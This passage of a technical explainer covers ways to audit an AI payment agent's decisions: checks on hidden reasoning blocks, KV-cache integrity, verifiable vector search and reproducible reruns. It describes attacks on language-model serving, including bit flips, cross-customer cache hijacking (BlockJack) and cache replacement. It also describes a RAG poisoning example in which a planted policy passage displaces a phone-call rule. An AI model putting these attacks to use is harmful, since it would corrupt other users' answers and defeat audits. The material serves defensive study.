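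The client can use the check to find faults in its own harness. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many providers, suggests having Anthropic's API drop the failing blocks and logging the list of them to audit edits to a transcript. If a bug had made the payment harness rewrite an old message, the edit would show up in the list. But blocks can fail for other reasons. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records that in January 2026 customers got invalid-signature errors when they moved blocks between Anthropic's own API and the Claude services on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic fixed a fault on its side, so those errors were not evidence of tampering by customers.

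An outside auditor gains much less, because only the provider can run the check and the auditor has to accept its word that a block is genuine. Although Anthropic calls the field a "signature", Green found no digital signature in it that an auditor could check. The check could still pass if the provider gave the model a different system prompt from the one it claimed, because the provider controls both sides of the comparison.

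A block that the company saved on the day of the payment might still be useful in a dispute, because a court could order the provider to decrypt it. But the court would need to know that the block can decrypt to only one text. Common forms of authenticated encryption, including the two that Green thought Anthropic might be using, don't guarantee this. Someone who prepares two keys in advance can construct a ciphertext that decrypts to a different text with each. A provider could fix this by publishing a commitment to its key, or by including a commitment to the reasoning in every block.

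The client learns little about the model's reasoning until someone decrypts the block. It can see roughly how long the reasoning was, and Green showed that the length can leak some information about the content. A cryptographic proof could in principle cover the hidden reasoning without revealing it, but current blocks don't contain one.

The readable text that sometimes accompanies a block is a summary. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summaries for Claude models, and the newer Claude models return one only if the client asks for it. No setting returns the original reasoning. OpenAI also offers summaries on request and hides the raw reasoning. A summary of R3 might state that the agent had confirmed the phone call but omit its doubts about who made it.

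On the next turn, Anthropic's server decrypts the block and gives the model the original reasoning, not the summary. If the block came without a summary, the server ignores any text that the client puts in the empty space. An employee could write "phone call confirmed with the bank" there, and the server would accept the block as genuine. The company's log would then contain an invented explanation next to an authentic block, and nobody outside Anthropic could compare the two.

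## Does the cached attention state match the text it stands for?

On later calls, the payment agent's model uses the numbers in the KV cache instead of the text of the policy page. If those numbers are wrong, the model may follow a policy that appears nowhere in the log.

### The size of the cache

For each new token, the model computes a third list of numbers, called a query, and compares it with the stored keys of the earlier tokens. The better a key matches, the more its token's stored value contributes to the result.

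Above the first layer, a token's key and value also depend on all the text before it. The rule about payments above €25,000 therefore has different keys and values after different system prompts, and the server can reuse them only if everything before the rule is also the same.

The model makes these comparisons several times in parallel at each layer, in units known as attention heads, and several heads often share one set of keys and values. For each token, the cache takes up

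2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, "KV heads" is the number of separate sets in a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. The configuration that Qwen, the model group of the Chinese company Alibaba, published for its small open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. With two bytes per number, each token needs

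2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes.

*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) uses a planning estimate of about 4.5 bytes per token for the text itself, so the cache is about 33,000 times as large. If the payment agent's context has 4,000 tokens, its text takes up 18 KB and its cache 590 MB.

The cache size per token varies by model. Kfir and Kfir calculate 31,104 bytes for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which can store keys and values in compressed form, and 327,680 for Llama-3.3-70B. They also calculate that if a personal assistant running Llama-3.1-8B handled 30,000 tokens a day, keeping a year of conversations would take 1.44 TB as caches and 49 MB as text.

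A provider could log a 32-byte hash of the cached numbers and discard the numbers themselves. But anyone checking the hash later would have to reproduce exactly the same numbers from the text, which is hard. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compares building a cache one token at a time, as happens while a model writes, with building it from the same tokens in a single pass. The results would be identical with exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the order of operations affects the rounding.

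The model answered 200 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, using BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The change of method altered the text that followed in 166 cases and the final answer in 49, but accuracy hardly changed, with 93 correct answers under one method and 95 under the other. In the 32-bit format FP32, none of the 200 continuations changed, but the two caches still differed slightly, so their hashes would have differed too. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports a similar divergence in FP16, another 16-bit format, between a model that uses a cache and one that recomputes everything.

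### A lookup key made from the text

Many companies run language models with vLLM, an open-source program that divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens. Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks, a technique known as prefix caching. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the program finds a block by computing a key:

key₁ = H(tokens 1–16, extras)  
key₂ = H(key₁, tokens 17–32, extras)

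The extras can include an adapter identifier, an image hash, and a salt, a string that limits sharing to requests with the same string. Each key includes the one before it, so the keys form a hash chain, and changing a word in the system prompt also changes every later key.

Since version 0.11, the program has used the hash function SHA-256 by default. Operators can choose a faster hash function instead, but two texts are then more likely to get the same key, and a request could receive the cache of a different text.

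Suppose the company's system prompt has 103 tokens. The first 96 fill six blocks, which the server can share, but it can't share the last seven because they don't fill a block. On the agent's next call, the server computes six keys and looks up the locations of the six blocks in the GPU's memory. The model then uses whatever those blocks contain.

The stored numbers can't be part of the key, because the server has to look up the key before it has the numbers. A correct key can therefore lead to wrong numbers. The numbers may have changed since the server stored them, the key may leave out a setting that affects them, or the server may have confused one request's blocks with another's.

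### One flipped bit

Memory chips occasionally flip a bit by accident. An attacker can also cause flips with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that it disturbs the rows next to it. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, simulated such errors in software by flipping a single bit in a shared block and comparing Qwen3-8B's answers before and after.

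A BF16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for its mantissa, which holds the digits. Yamamoto and Matsuura tested each of the 16 positions with five batch sizes, 30 times each, for a total of 2,400 trials. Four of the positions show the range:

| Flipped bit | Requests with a changed answer | Trials that ended in gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 0 of 150 |
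| Highest mantissa bit | 42.7% | 0 of 150 |
| Sign | 45.9% | 0 of 150 |
| Highest exponent bit | 91.9% | 127 of 150 |

At 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1% of the trials ended in gibberish. When the answer changed, it usually stayed fluent and on topic but used some different words. In one case, "Helium" became "Oxygen". An operator monitoring the service for gibberish would miss these errors. Requests that began with other text were unaffected in all 120 trials that tested for this, so most customers would see nothing wrong.

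The damage lasts for as long as the block stays in the cache. In another 240 runs on two models, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped a bit and then sent 100 requests in each run. The share of altered answers did not fall over those requests. They didn't test longer runs, but vLLM tends to keep blocks that many requests use, so an error in the cached copy of a popular system prompt could last much longer.

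These figures count changed words, not wrong decisions, so they don't measure how often a flipped bit would turn the payment agent's "hold" into "approve". The smallest flips may matter less than ordinary rounding. Rebuilding the cache in BF16 changed 83% of continuations in the GPQA test, while flipping the lowest mantissa bit changed 20% of answers, although the two tests used different tasks.

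Yamamoto and Matsuura also did not carry out a physical attack, which would require finding the right block in memory and flipping a useful bit in it. They note that nobody had demonstrated this for a shared block. In April 2026 they sent a patch to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they didn't consider the threat plausible in current deployments. Error-correcting memory can repair single bit flips, but operators often leave it off on GPUs that use GDDR, a common type of graphics memory.

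The patch computes a SHA-256 hash of a block's numbers when the block is complete, and again on every cache hit. If the two hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it. In a test, the check caught all 120 flips and raised no false alarms over 3,000 requests without flips. The model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that Yamamoto and Matsuura attribute to noise.

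That test handled one request at a time, on a workstation whose processor and GPU share memory. On a server with a separate GPU, each check would first have to copy the block to the processor. A block of 16 tokens takes up 2.25 MiB for this model, so a hit on a 10,000-token prefix would require copying and hashing about 1.5 GB. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore call the overhead they measured a lower bound. A precaution with less overhead is to recompute every block after a fixed time, which limits the damage from a corrupted block but doesn't detect the corruption.

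A bit can still flip after the check but before the GPU reads the block. The checksum also can't show that the numbers were right when the server stored them, because it would still match if they came from the wrong adapter.

### The right text under the wrong settings

The shared caches that Song and colleagues studied failed in this way. vLLM's own keys include the adapter, but separate software called a connector computes new keys for the shared cache. All three vLLM connectors they examined left out the adapter, the salt, and the version and numerical precision of the model's weights. They reproduced the failure on 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

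The drop in accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64 comes from one of these experiments, in which a model labelled 100 short reviews as positive or negative. The model received the cache from a second adapter, trained to give the opposite labels, and 32 right answers became wrong while two wrong answers became right. A cache from an adapter that disagreed less would presumably do less harm.

In a related experiment, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.76 when a quarter of the cached prefix (33 tokens) came from the other configuration. A larger share did not lower accuracy further.

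The effect of other settings varied widely. When servers held the same weights at different precision, 34 of 40 outputs changed, but Song and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy. Mixing two versions of the weights, again trained to disagree, lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. When servers stored the cache in different number formats, accuracy on reasoning questions fell to zero.

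A mix-up between model versions could easily go unnoticed in a log, because the log would correctly name the new model whether or not the server reused attention state from the old one. Suppose the provider updates the weights behind a model's name on Monday, and a new server starts on Tuesday. Its own cache is empty, so it loads what it can from the shared cache, including attention state that the old version computed. In a test of this situation, all 100 requests received old state and accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.92 when the cache keys kept the versions apart.

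We don't know how often this happens in practice, because records of real traffic don't include the settings. In workloads that Song and colleagues built, between 1.5% and 83.5% of requests received foreign numbers, depending on how often the servers needed the shared cache. In a fleet of four servers, the rate was 10% when requests went to whichever server was free, and close to zero when similar requests kept going to the same server.

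Song and colleagues propose a rule for the keys, which they call the KV provenance contract. For a text x and two sets of settings, c₁ and c₂, it requires that

KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂) ⇒ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).

Cache keys must differ whenever the settings would produce different cached values. They must also differ between customers who aren't allowed to share, even if the values would be identical.

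Following the rule requires all the servers to identify a setting in the same way. SGLang, a program similar to vLLM, identified an adapter by its name and file path. When the researchers replaced the file's contents, the key stayed the same and the server reused the numbers cached for the old adapter. Their version for SGLang hashes the contents instead, but their version for vLLM uses the adapter's name. Retraining an adapter under the same name could presumably still cause vLLM to reuse the old numbers.

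With the new keys, the time to the first token changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the variation between runs. The main drawback is storage, because the servers now keep a separate copy for each combination of settings. With four combinations, the stored data grew from 214 MB to 856 MB. When the data exceeded a fixed limit, throughput fell from 42 requests per second to 15.

The contract covers only settings that somebody has listed. Song and colleagues also wrote a tool that changes one setting at a time and reports any that affect the numbers but not the key. The tool found a setting they had deliberately left out, but only because they had included it among the settings to try.

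### Another request's block

Correct numbers under a correct key can still reach the wrong request. For each request, vLLM keeps a table of the blocks that hold its context. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 past bugs in how vLLM and SGLang manage these blocks, and reports eight new ones. In one of the old bugs, the server marked a block as free although later requests could still look it up. A new request then wrote its own numbers there, and later requests with the original text received the new request's numbers. Bugs like this don't crash the server, because every address it uses is valid.

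KVGuard, a tool by Cheong and colleagues, records which requests may read or write each block and which parts of the block contain data. It detected all 29 old bugs. On a model with 14 billion parameters, it slowed each output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang, but on a 1-billion-parameter model a token could take 3.67 times as long. Cheong and colleagues designed it for testing software before release, not for permanent use. KVGuard doesn't check the cached numbers, so it would miss a flipped bit.

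An attacker could also cause this kind of confusion deliberately. In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) redirected requests to blocks that belonged to another customer. In one version, the answer the attacker received revealed parts of the victim's context on all seven models they tried. In the other, the attacker's text influenced the answer the victim received.

A test of the second version used 248 medical questions, with five other models as judges. In 5.2% to 41.1% of cases, depending on the model and the judge, the altered answer recommended less urgent care and still seemed to fit the patient's question. The judges often disagreed (their figures for Llama-3.2-1B ranged from 5.2% to 31.9%), so the exact rates deserve little weight. But the victim would have had no obvious reason to be suspicious, and a log of the victim's messages would have been accurate.

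Wang and colleagues also used Rowhammer to cause the fault physically, and got the intended result in 11 of 20 attempts. They did this in the main memory of a computer they controlled, and did not demonstrate the full attack on a GPU. The experiment still makes the risk of bit flips in this software harder to dismiss. vLLM's maintainers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026.

The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a program based on it, have written patches that make the server keep a second record of the blocks assigned to each request and check the table against it before using a block. Both patches stopped every corruption that Wang and colleagues tried, but they add some work to each request. A provider can also run a separate copy of the program, with its own cache, for each customer. A wrong entry could then point only to that customer's own blocks, but the provider would lose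 the savings from sharing blocks and from processing different customers' requests together.

### A replaced history

An attacker with write access to the cache can replace its contents directly, without redirecting anything. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) replaced part of a model's cache with state from a text about the life of stars while the model was answering a question about espresso. In 64 of 324 configurations, the model changed the subject to stars, although the user-visible prompt was still about espresso.

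The topic changed in 64 cases, all of which involved replacing the numbers at every layer of the model. The listed settings imply that 108 configurations did this, so the topic changed in about 59% of them. Replacing the numbers at a quarter of the layers never changed the topic. Some answers switched immediately, while others continued about coffee for a long time first. In some runs the model produced only repetitive or incoherent text.

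This attacker could replace a plain checksum along with the numbers, so a stored cache needs a message authentication code. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes VeilKV, a prototype that encrypts stored caches and adds these codes. Each code depends on the model, the text so far, the layer and the block's position, so numbers from the text about stars would fail the check in the conversation about espresso.

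VeilKV also ties the private part of a cache to its owner and to a single request, which prevents the kind of replay that Green found with reasoning blocks. The prototype only simulates the hardware that would guard its keys, and its security depends on the attacker being unable to restore an older copy of its records. The check happens before decryption, so it doesn't cover later changes to the numbers in the GPU's memory.

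### Rebuilding from checked text

If a stored cache fails a check, the server can compute it again from the text, provided that the text is intact. Kfir and Kfir's design for an assistant's memory stores one hash for the text of each past conversation and another for its cache. When the assistant needs the conversation, the server

1. checks the text against its hash, and looks for an undamaged copy if the check fails;
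2. checks the cache against its own hash, and confirms that the model and settings are still the same;
3. rebuilds the cache from the checked text if either part of step 2 fails.

If no intact text exists, the system marks the conversation as unavailable. It never treats the cache as the record of what somebody wrote. The payment company could use the same rule for the memory note about the phone call, but it should also record the text's hash in a log the attacker can't change.

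To rebuild a cache, the model must process the text again, which is the work the cache was supposed to save. Kfir and Kfir calculated the overhead of their design but have not measured it. Even loading intact caches can be slow. For 300 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, Llama-3.1-8B's caches total 79 GB, which would take about 16 seconds to load at an assumed 5 GB per second.

A rebuilt cache represents the text correctly, but rounding may make it differ from the cache used for the original answer. An auditor who reran the March payment decision in December might get different wording, or occasionally a different decision, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

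### When the provider is the suspect

All these checks normally run on the provider's machines. They protect customers from one another and from hardware faults and bugs, but a dishonest provider can compute a valid checksum for any numbers. It can also put one set of settings into the key and use another. The number of cached tokens that an API reports is only the provider's claim to have reused something.

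A provider could make the lookup easier to audit by logging the keys of the blocks it reused. An auditor with the text, the settings and any salt could then compute the same keys. This would require a format that gives the same result on every machine. According to vLLM, its default format may not do so across software versions, but an alternative does. If the provider logged the keys honestly, matching keys would show that it had looked up the right text under the declared settings, but not what was in the blocks.

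Rebuilding the cache from the text helps most against a dishonest provider, because an auditor can do it without the provider's cache. The auditor needs the full text, a commitment to it that predates the dispute, and the model's weights, which many providers keep secret. The rebuilt cache contains roughly the numbers the model should have used. Evidence of what it actually used has to come from the original computation, for instance from a cryptographic proof that includes a commitment to the KV cache, or from hardware that encrypts the GPU's memory. Without such evidence, the auditor can only compare the provider's answers with those generated from the rebuilt cache. That comparison has to allow for rounding, so a small enough alteration would go unnoticed.

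## Can a search result be proved to come from the agreed collection?

A correct KV cache doesn't help if the text it was computed from is wrong or incomplete. In the payment case, a search chose part of that text, the policy page. Fetching text for a model this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If the search had missed the rule about phone calls, the model could have approved the payment without having that rule in its context.

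A separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each passage in the collection into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The embedding model also turns the question into a vector, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are nearest to it.

Companies often rent search from a provider and see only the passages it returns. In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) list ways the provider could cheat. It could search less thoroughly to save money, answer from an old version of the collection, or move some passages up or down the ranking.

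The provider can publish a commitment to a snapshot, one fixed version of the collection. A Merkle proof then shows that a returned passage is in the snapshot. Showing that the agreed search rule should have returned exactly these passages is much harder, because nothing in the returned passages indicates that another is missing.

### Five passages, one of them dropped

Suppose the collection has five passages and each vector is a single number. The vector for the agent's question is 5, and the agent asks for the two nearest passages.

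| Passage | Number | Distance from the question |
|---|---|---|
| A: phone calls before payments to changed accounts | 6 | 1 |
| B: how to record a supplier's new account | 3 | 2 |
| C: who may approve which amounts | 2 | 3 |
| D: travel expenses | 9 | 4 |
| E: office hours | 10 | 5 |

The right answer is A and B. If the provider silently drops A and returns B and C, the Merkle proofs for B and C succeed because both passages are genuine. An employee who already had a copy of A could ask for its Merkle proof and point out that A is nearer to the query than C. The agent can't do this because it doesn't know what the collection contains, which is why it is searching.

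The provider could reveal all five vectors and let the company repeat the search. If the collection is large or confidential, it can give a zero-knowledge proof instead, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the hidden data. In V3DB, the system that Qiu and colleagues built, the provider supplies a second list of the candidates, with the nearest ones first, and the proof establishes that

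1. the distances follow from the committed data;
2. the second list has exactly the same entries as the first;
3. the returned passages are in order, and no other entry is nearer than the last of them.

To compare the two lists, the proof subtracts each entry from a random number α and multiplies the results. With α = 10, the distances in the example give 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 15,120. If the provider replaced A with a second copy of B, the product would be 8 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 13,440, and the proof would fail. V3DB combines each passage's identity with its distance, and draws α from a range so large that a false match is practically impossible. If the provider kept A but moved it to the end of the list, the third check would fail, because A is nearer than C. If the provider gave A a distance of 8, the first check would fail.

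### Searching by clusters

Checking every passage in this way quickly takes too much computation as the collection grows. With a million passages and 1,024 numbers per vector, the proof would have to cover about a billion multiplications for each question. Ordinary search engines avoid that much work by using approximate search, which looks at only part of the collection and sometimes misses the nearest passage.

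V3DB uses a common method called IVF-PQ, which groups the vectors into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are nearest to the question. To compress each vector, it subtracts the cluster's centre, cuts the remainder into blocks, and replaces each block with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook. With eight blocks and 256 entries per codebook, a vector takes eight bytes. To estimate a vector's distance from the question, the search adds eight values from a table that it computes for the question.

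In the example, B and C could form one cluster with its centre at 2.5, and A, D and E another with its centre at about 8.3. The question, at 5, is nearer to the first centre. If the agreed rule were to search only the nearest cluster, the correct result would be B and C, the same passages that the cheating provider returned. A valid proof therefore shows only that the provider followed the rule, so the company has to agree on a thorough enough rule beforehand.

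A zero-knowledge proof of this kind needs the same sequence of steps for every question, but clusters differ in size. V3DB therefore gives every cluster the same number of slots, moves surplus vectors to clusters with room, and fills empty slots with dummy entries that can never be selected. It builds a Merkle tree over each cluster's slots and another over all the clusters and their centres. The second tree's root and a hash of the codebooks identify the snapshot. When the collection changes, the provider publishes a new commitment.

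The provider answers questions at normal speed and computes a proof only when somebody challenges an answer. Qiu and colleagues measured the cost on a server with 256 processor cores and 1 TiB of memory. They compared V3DB with a direct version that sorts the candidates and looks up table values inside the proof:

| Slots in the index | Version | Proving time | Peak memory | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
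| 8,192 | Direct | 2.9 s | 12.5 GiB | 156 kB |
| 8,192 | V3DB | 0.8 s | 11.1 GiB | 144 kB |
| 65,536 | Direct | 527 s | 747 GiB | 284 kB |
| 65,536 | V3DB | 24 s | 447 GiB | 249 kB |

On the larger index, V3DB was about 22 times as fast as the direct version and used 40% less memory, because it replaces sorting and table lookups with comparisons of lists. The direct version was slightly faster in a deliberately tiny test. These results don't show how V3DB compares with other systems. Checking a V3DB proof took at most about 11 milliseconds in these tests.

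The proving time depends more on how thoroughly the provider searches than on the size of the collection. Qiu and colleagues also tested SIFT1M, a standard collection of a million image descriptors with 128 numbers each. With settings chosen for fast proofs, a proof took 6.4 seconds, and the true nearest vector came first for 45% of the questions and was among the first 100 for 87%. With settings chosen for accuracy, a proof took 29 seconds, and those figures rose to 50% and 96%.

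Most of this inaccuracy comes from IVF-PQ itself, since an ordinary version was about as accurate. Search engines can often correct the order by comparing the best candidates again with full vectors, but V3DB's proof doesn't cover that step. V3DB also takes longer to build the index. For a million vectors with 960 numbers each, the accurate index took 76 minutes, compared with six for the ordinary version.

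### Searching by graph

Many search engines instead use HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbours in a layered graph. The search starts at a fixed entry point and keeps moving to whichever neighbour is nearest to the question. The sparse upper layers let it cover long distances quickly. In the bottom layer, which contains every vector, it keeps a short list of the best candidates and explores their neighbours until no unexplored candidate could improve the list.

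Suppose the five passages form a chain, C–B–A–D–E, and the search starts at D. It finds A and E, moves to A because A is nearer, and finds B from there. B leads to C, which is no better than the two candidates it already has, so the search returns A and B.

This method finds near vectors well because each step depends on the distances measured so far, but that dependence also makes the search hard to prove with a fixed sequence of steps. In *Atlas*, Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) rearrange the search to make it easier to prove. They join the upper layers into one graph, and at each step they merge all the neighbours of the current vector into the candidate list at once. They prove that the rearranged search returns the same result as the original.

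For example, suppose a list with room for two candidates contains distances 5 and 8, and the next neighbours have distances 3, 7 and 9. The search ends up with 3 and 5 regardless of the order in which it adds the neighbours, so the proof only has to cover the finished merge.

A provider could still try to hide A by marking it as already seen, which would keep it off the candidate list. Atlas's proof therefore requires every vector with that mark to appear among the neighbours from an earlier step. It also requires all the vectors marked as new to be different from one another, so the provider can't count one twice.

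Atlas limits the number of steps in each search and, at the limit, stops with the candidates found so far. With a limit high enough for 95% of test searches to finish, the share of questions for which the true nearest vector came first fell by less than 0.8 percentage points on collections of whole-number vectors. Rounding other vectors to eight bits lowered this share more, by up to 5.2 points on the collection with 960 numbers per vector.

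Preparing the index in advance keeps the work needed for each proof from growing in proportion to the collection. On a 96-core server, Atlas took 0.80 seconds to prove a search over a million vectors and 1.98 seconds for 100 million. Each proof was 16.5 kB. The search ranked the true nearest vector first for more than 90% of the questions.

Those vectors had only 128 numbers each, fewer than text embedding models often produce. With 960 numbers, a proof over a million vectors took 37 seconds and 75.5 kB. In a complete RAG system that answered questions about text, Atlas took 13.3 seconds at its best setting. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answer scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. The two-second result is therefore not a reliable estimate of how long it would take to prove a search over policy pages.

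### Letting the client repeat the search

Proofs take fewer computing resources if the client may see part of the index. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VIDA, a system for a data owner who builds and signs an index, then hands it to an untrusted search provider. This would suit the payment company if it kept its own policy collection and rented only the search service.

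For each question, the provider sends the part of the graph that the search visited, with Merkle proofs up to the signed root. The client then repeats the search on that part. If the provider leaves out A, the client finds A in D's list of neighbours but has no data for it, and rejects the answer. If the provider removes A from D's list, D's hash changes and its proof no longer matches the signed root.

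In the simplest version, the client also receives every visited vector in full. For a collection of a million text vectors with 3,072 numbers each, the proof came to 77.6 MB, and vectors made up 93% of it. VIDA sends a short commitment to each vector instead, and the client computes the distance from

distance² = |x|² + |q|² − 2⟨x, q⟩,

where x is the passage's vector and q the question's. The symbol |x| stands for the vector's length, and ⟨x, q⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors' numbers in pairs and adds the results. For passage A, this gives 36 + 25 − 60 = 1. The data owner has signed the length of x, the client knows q, and the provider proves the inner product. A single proof covers the inner products of all the visited vectors, which reduced the total time by 92% on average compared with a separate proof for each.

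On a 40-megabit mobile connection, a search with 100 results took 0.63 seconds with VIDA, including transfer and checking, and 16.7 seconds with an earlier system that sends full vectors. VIDA's added time on a slow connection suggests that its proof is roughly half a megabyte. Zhou and colleagues tested collections of up to 200 million vectors. VIDA took about 5.5 times as long as the earlier system to prepare an index.

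A RAG system usually needs fewer than 100 passages, and VIDA has less of an advantage when retrieving so few. With ten results and a modest accuracy target, a version of the earlier system that uses compressed vectors to rule out distant passages took 118 milliseconds, and the corresponding version of VIDA took 242.

VIDA also reveals the identifiers and links of the visited passages. The client learns exact inner products, so it could solve for a hidden vector by asking enough different questions. This leakage doesn't matter if the company owns the collection, but a publisher selling access to its archive would probably object.

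### Time, proof size and privacy

Several other groups published zero-knowledge proofs of search in 2026. *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters, with a reported time of 96 seconds to prove a search over a 37 GB dataset. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses clusters, but compares full vectors instead of compressed codes, which avoids the loss of accuracy from compression. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph and takes about 50 seconds on a single processor thread for a million vectors.

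| System | Search method | Collection | Proving time | Proof size | What the client learns about the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB | Clusters, compressed vectors | 1 million vectors | 6.4–29 s | 144–249 kB on smaller indexes | Only the result |
| VeriRAG | Clusters | 37 GB | 96 s | – | Dataset stays private |
| VERIF | Clusters, full vectors | 32 million vectors | 5.9 s | – | Only the result |
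| Atlas | Graph | 100 million vectors | 2.0 s | 16.5 kB | Only the result |
| VIDA | Graph | 1 million long vectors | 0.63 s in total | about 0.5 MB | The visited part |

The systems ran on different machines, with different vectors and accuracy targets, so the times give only a rough ranking. Avramov and colleagues compared systems more closely on similar hardware. Atlas took 0.64 seconds to exceed the 50% accuracy that V3DB reached in 29 seconds. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, Atlas had an answer score of 60.3 in 2.5 seconds, while VeriRAG scored 46.9 in 6.6 seconds. Qwen2-7B, which generated the answers, is an old model, but the difference still shows how much the retrieved passages affect answer quality.

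Graph search therefore seems the better choice even with a proof, although these comparisons come from Atlas's own developers. In V3DB, Atlas and VIDA, the provider can still read the question. In *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) work on hiding the question as well as verifying the result.

### Correct searches with the wrong inputs

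The proof usually doesn't cover the embedding step. V3DB starts from the question's vector, and Qiu and colleagues leave it to other systems to prove how the embedding model produced it. If the provider computes this vector, it can cheat by changing it. In the example, changing the question's number from 5 to 3 would make B and C the nearest passages, and the proof of that search would still be valid. The company can prevent this by running the embedding model itself or by recomputing the vector when it checks the proof.

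A dishonest provider can also build a bad index before committing to it. The provider could leave A without any incoming links, so no search reaches it, or put A in the wrong cluster. Qiu and colleagues describe their guarantee as relative to the snapshot, even one the operator has manipulated. Avramov and colleagues also treat graph quality as a separate matter, though they note that existing techniques could prove that the graph's links connect nearby vectors. VIDA avoids the problem only because its design assumes that the data owner who built the index is trustworthy.

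The text needs protection too. Atlas proves which vectors are the result, and VIDA's hashes cover identifiers and vectors, so a provider could return the right identifier with altered text. A separate Merkle tree that links each identifier to a hash of its passage would make the alteration detectable. In V3DB, the hash could go directly into the slot.

Finally, a proof can refer to an outdated snapshot. V3DB leaves the application to establish which commitment is current, for instance through a public log. V3DB also cannot force a provider to produce a proof, so the company needs a contract that treats a refusal as a failed check. It also needs a signed copy of each answer, because otherwise the provider could later claim to have returned A and B.

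### Poisoned collections

An attacker who can add documents to the collection doesn't need to interfere with the search. Avramov and colleagues cite *PoisonedRAG*, a study of attacks in which planted documents control a model's answer once the search retrieves them.

Suppose an attacker edits the policy pages to add passage F, which states that an email from the supplier can replace the phone call. The attacker words it like the question a payment agent would ask, so its number is 5 and its distance is 0. The search now returns F and A, which contradict each other. If the attacker adds a similar passage, G, the search returns F and G, and the phone-call rule disappears from the results although nobody removed it from the pages. Both false passages are in the snapshot and are the nearest to the question, so every proof in this section would succeed.

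To catch F, the company has to control what enters the collection. It could require an authorised employee to sign each passage, and it could compare every new snapshot with the previous one before the provider starts using it. This works if the company can read the collection. If the collection is private to the provider, the zero-knowledge proof that protects the provider's data also prevents the client from looking for planted passages, so an auditor with access would have to look for them.

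Even a correct search over a clean collection doesn't show that the model received the full result, because the harness may have truncated it. Avramov and colleagues suggest combining Atlas with a proof of the model's own computation. Until that is practical, the log should include a hash of each passage as it entered the context, which the verifier can compare with the passages the search proof covers.

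## Can an auditor recompute the output from the logged context?

Suppose the payment company's log holds the full text that the model is said to have received, and an early commitment shows that nobody has edited it since. An auditor can then recompute the output by running the same model on that text and checking whether it produces the logged answer. Recomputation tests whether the output followed from the logged context, and it can sometimes expose a log that differs from what the model received.

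With an ordinary program, any mismatch between the recomputed and logged outputs would show that something was wrong. Language models, however, often answer identical requests differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most probable next token.

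### Why honest reruns differ

As with rebuilt caches, the cause is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in the 16-bit format FP16:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1  
65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

FP16 has no way to write −65,503, so in the second line the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

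A model's computation consists largely of long sums, which the GPU divides among many small units. Servers usually process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the GPU divides a sum. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the company Thinking Machines, who conclude that changes in load, and therefore in batch size, are the main reason answers vary. So the payment agent's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The type of GPU can also change the result. Badash and colleagues ran a short multiplication whose exact result is 0.002, and an A100 returned 0.0020 while an L40S returned 0.

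These errors are usually tiny, but they affect the logits, the scores the model gives to every possible next token. If the two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied, a tiny error can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, and the rest of the answer can change completely.

The same problem affects an auditor who recomputes the question's vector to check a search. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that changing the batch size shifted numbers in such vectors by about 0.0000001 in a 32-bit format, 0.0001 in FP16, and up to 0.03 in a compressed 8-bit format.

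### Making every run identical

One solution is to force every run to add numbers in the same order. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) fixes the software, driver version, GPU type and random seed, and uses custom GPU routines that add in a set order. Two machines with H100 GPUs ran 1,000 prompts, and every hash of the prompt, logits and answer matched across 10,000 runs. The outputs also matched when the batch size varied by 20%. Latency rose by about 1.8%. But no outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, so the auditor needs the same type of GPU as the provider. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during testing, until the team turned on error correction.

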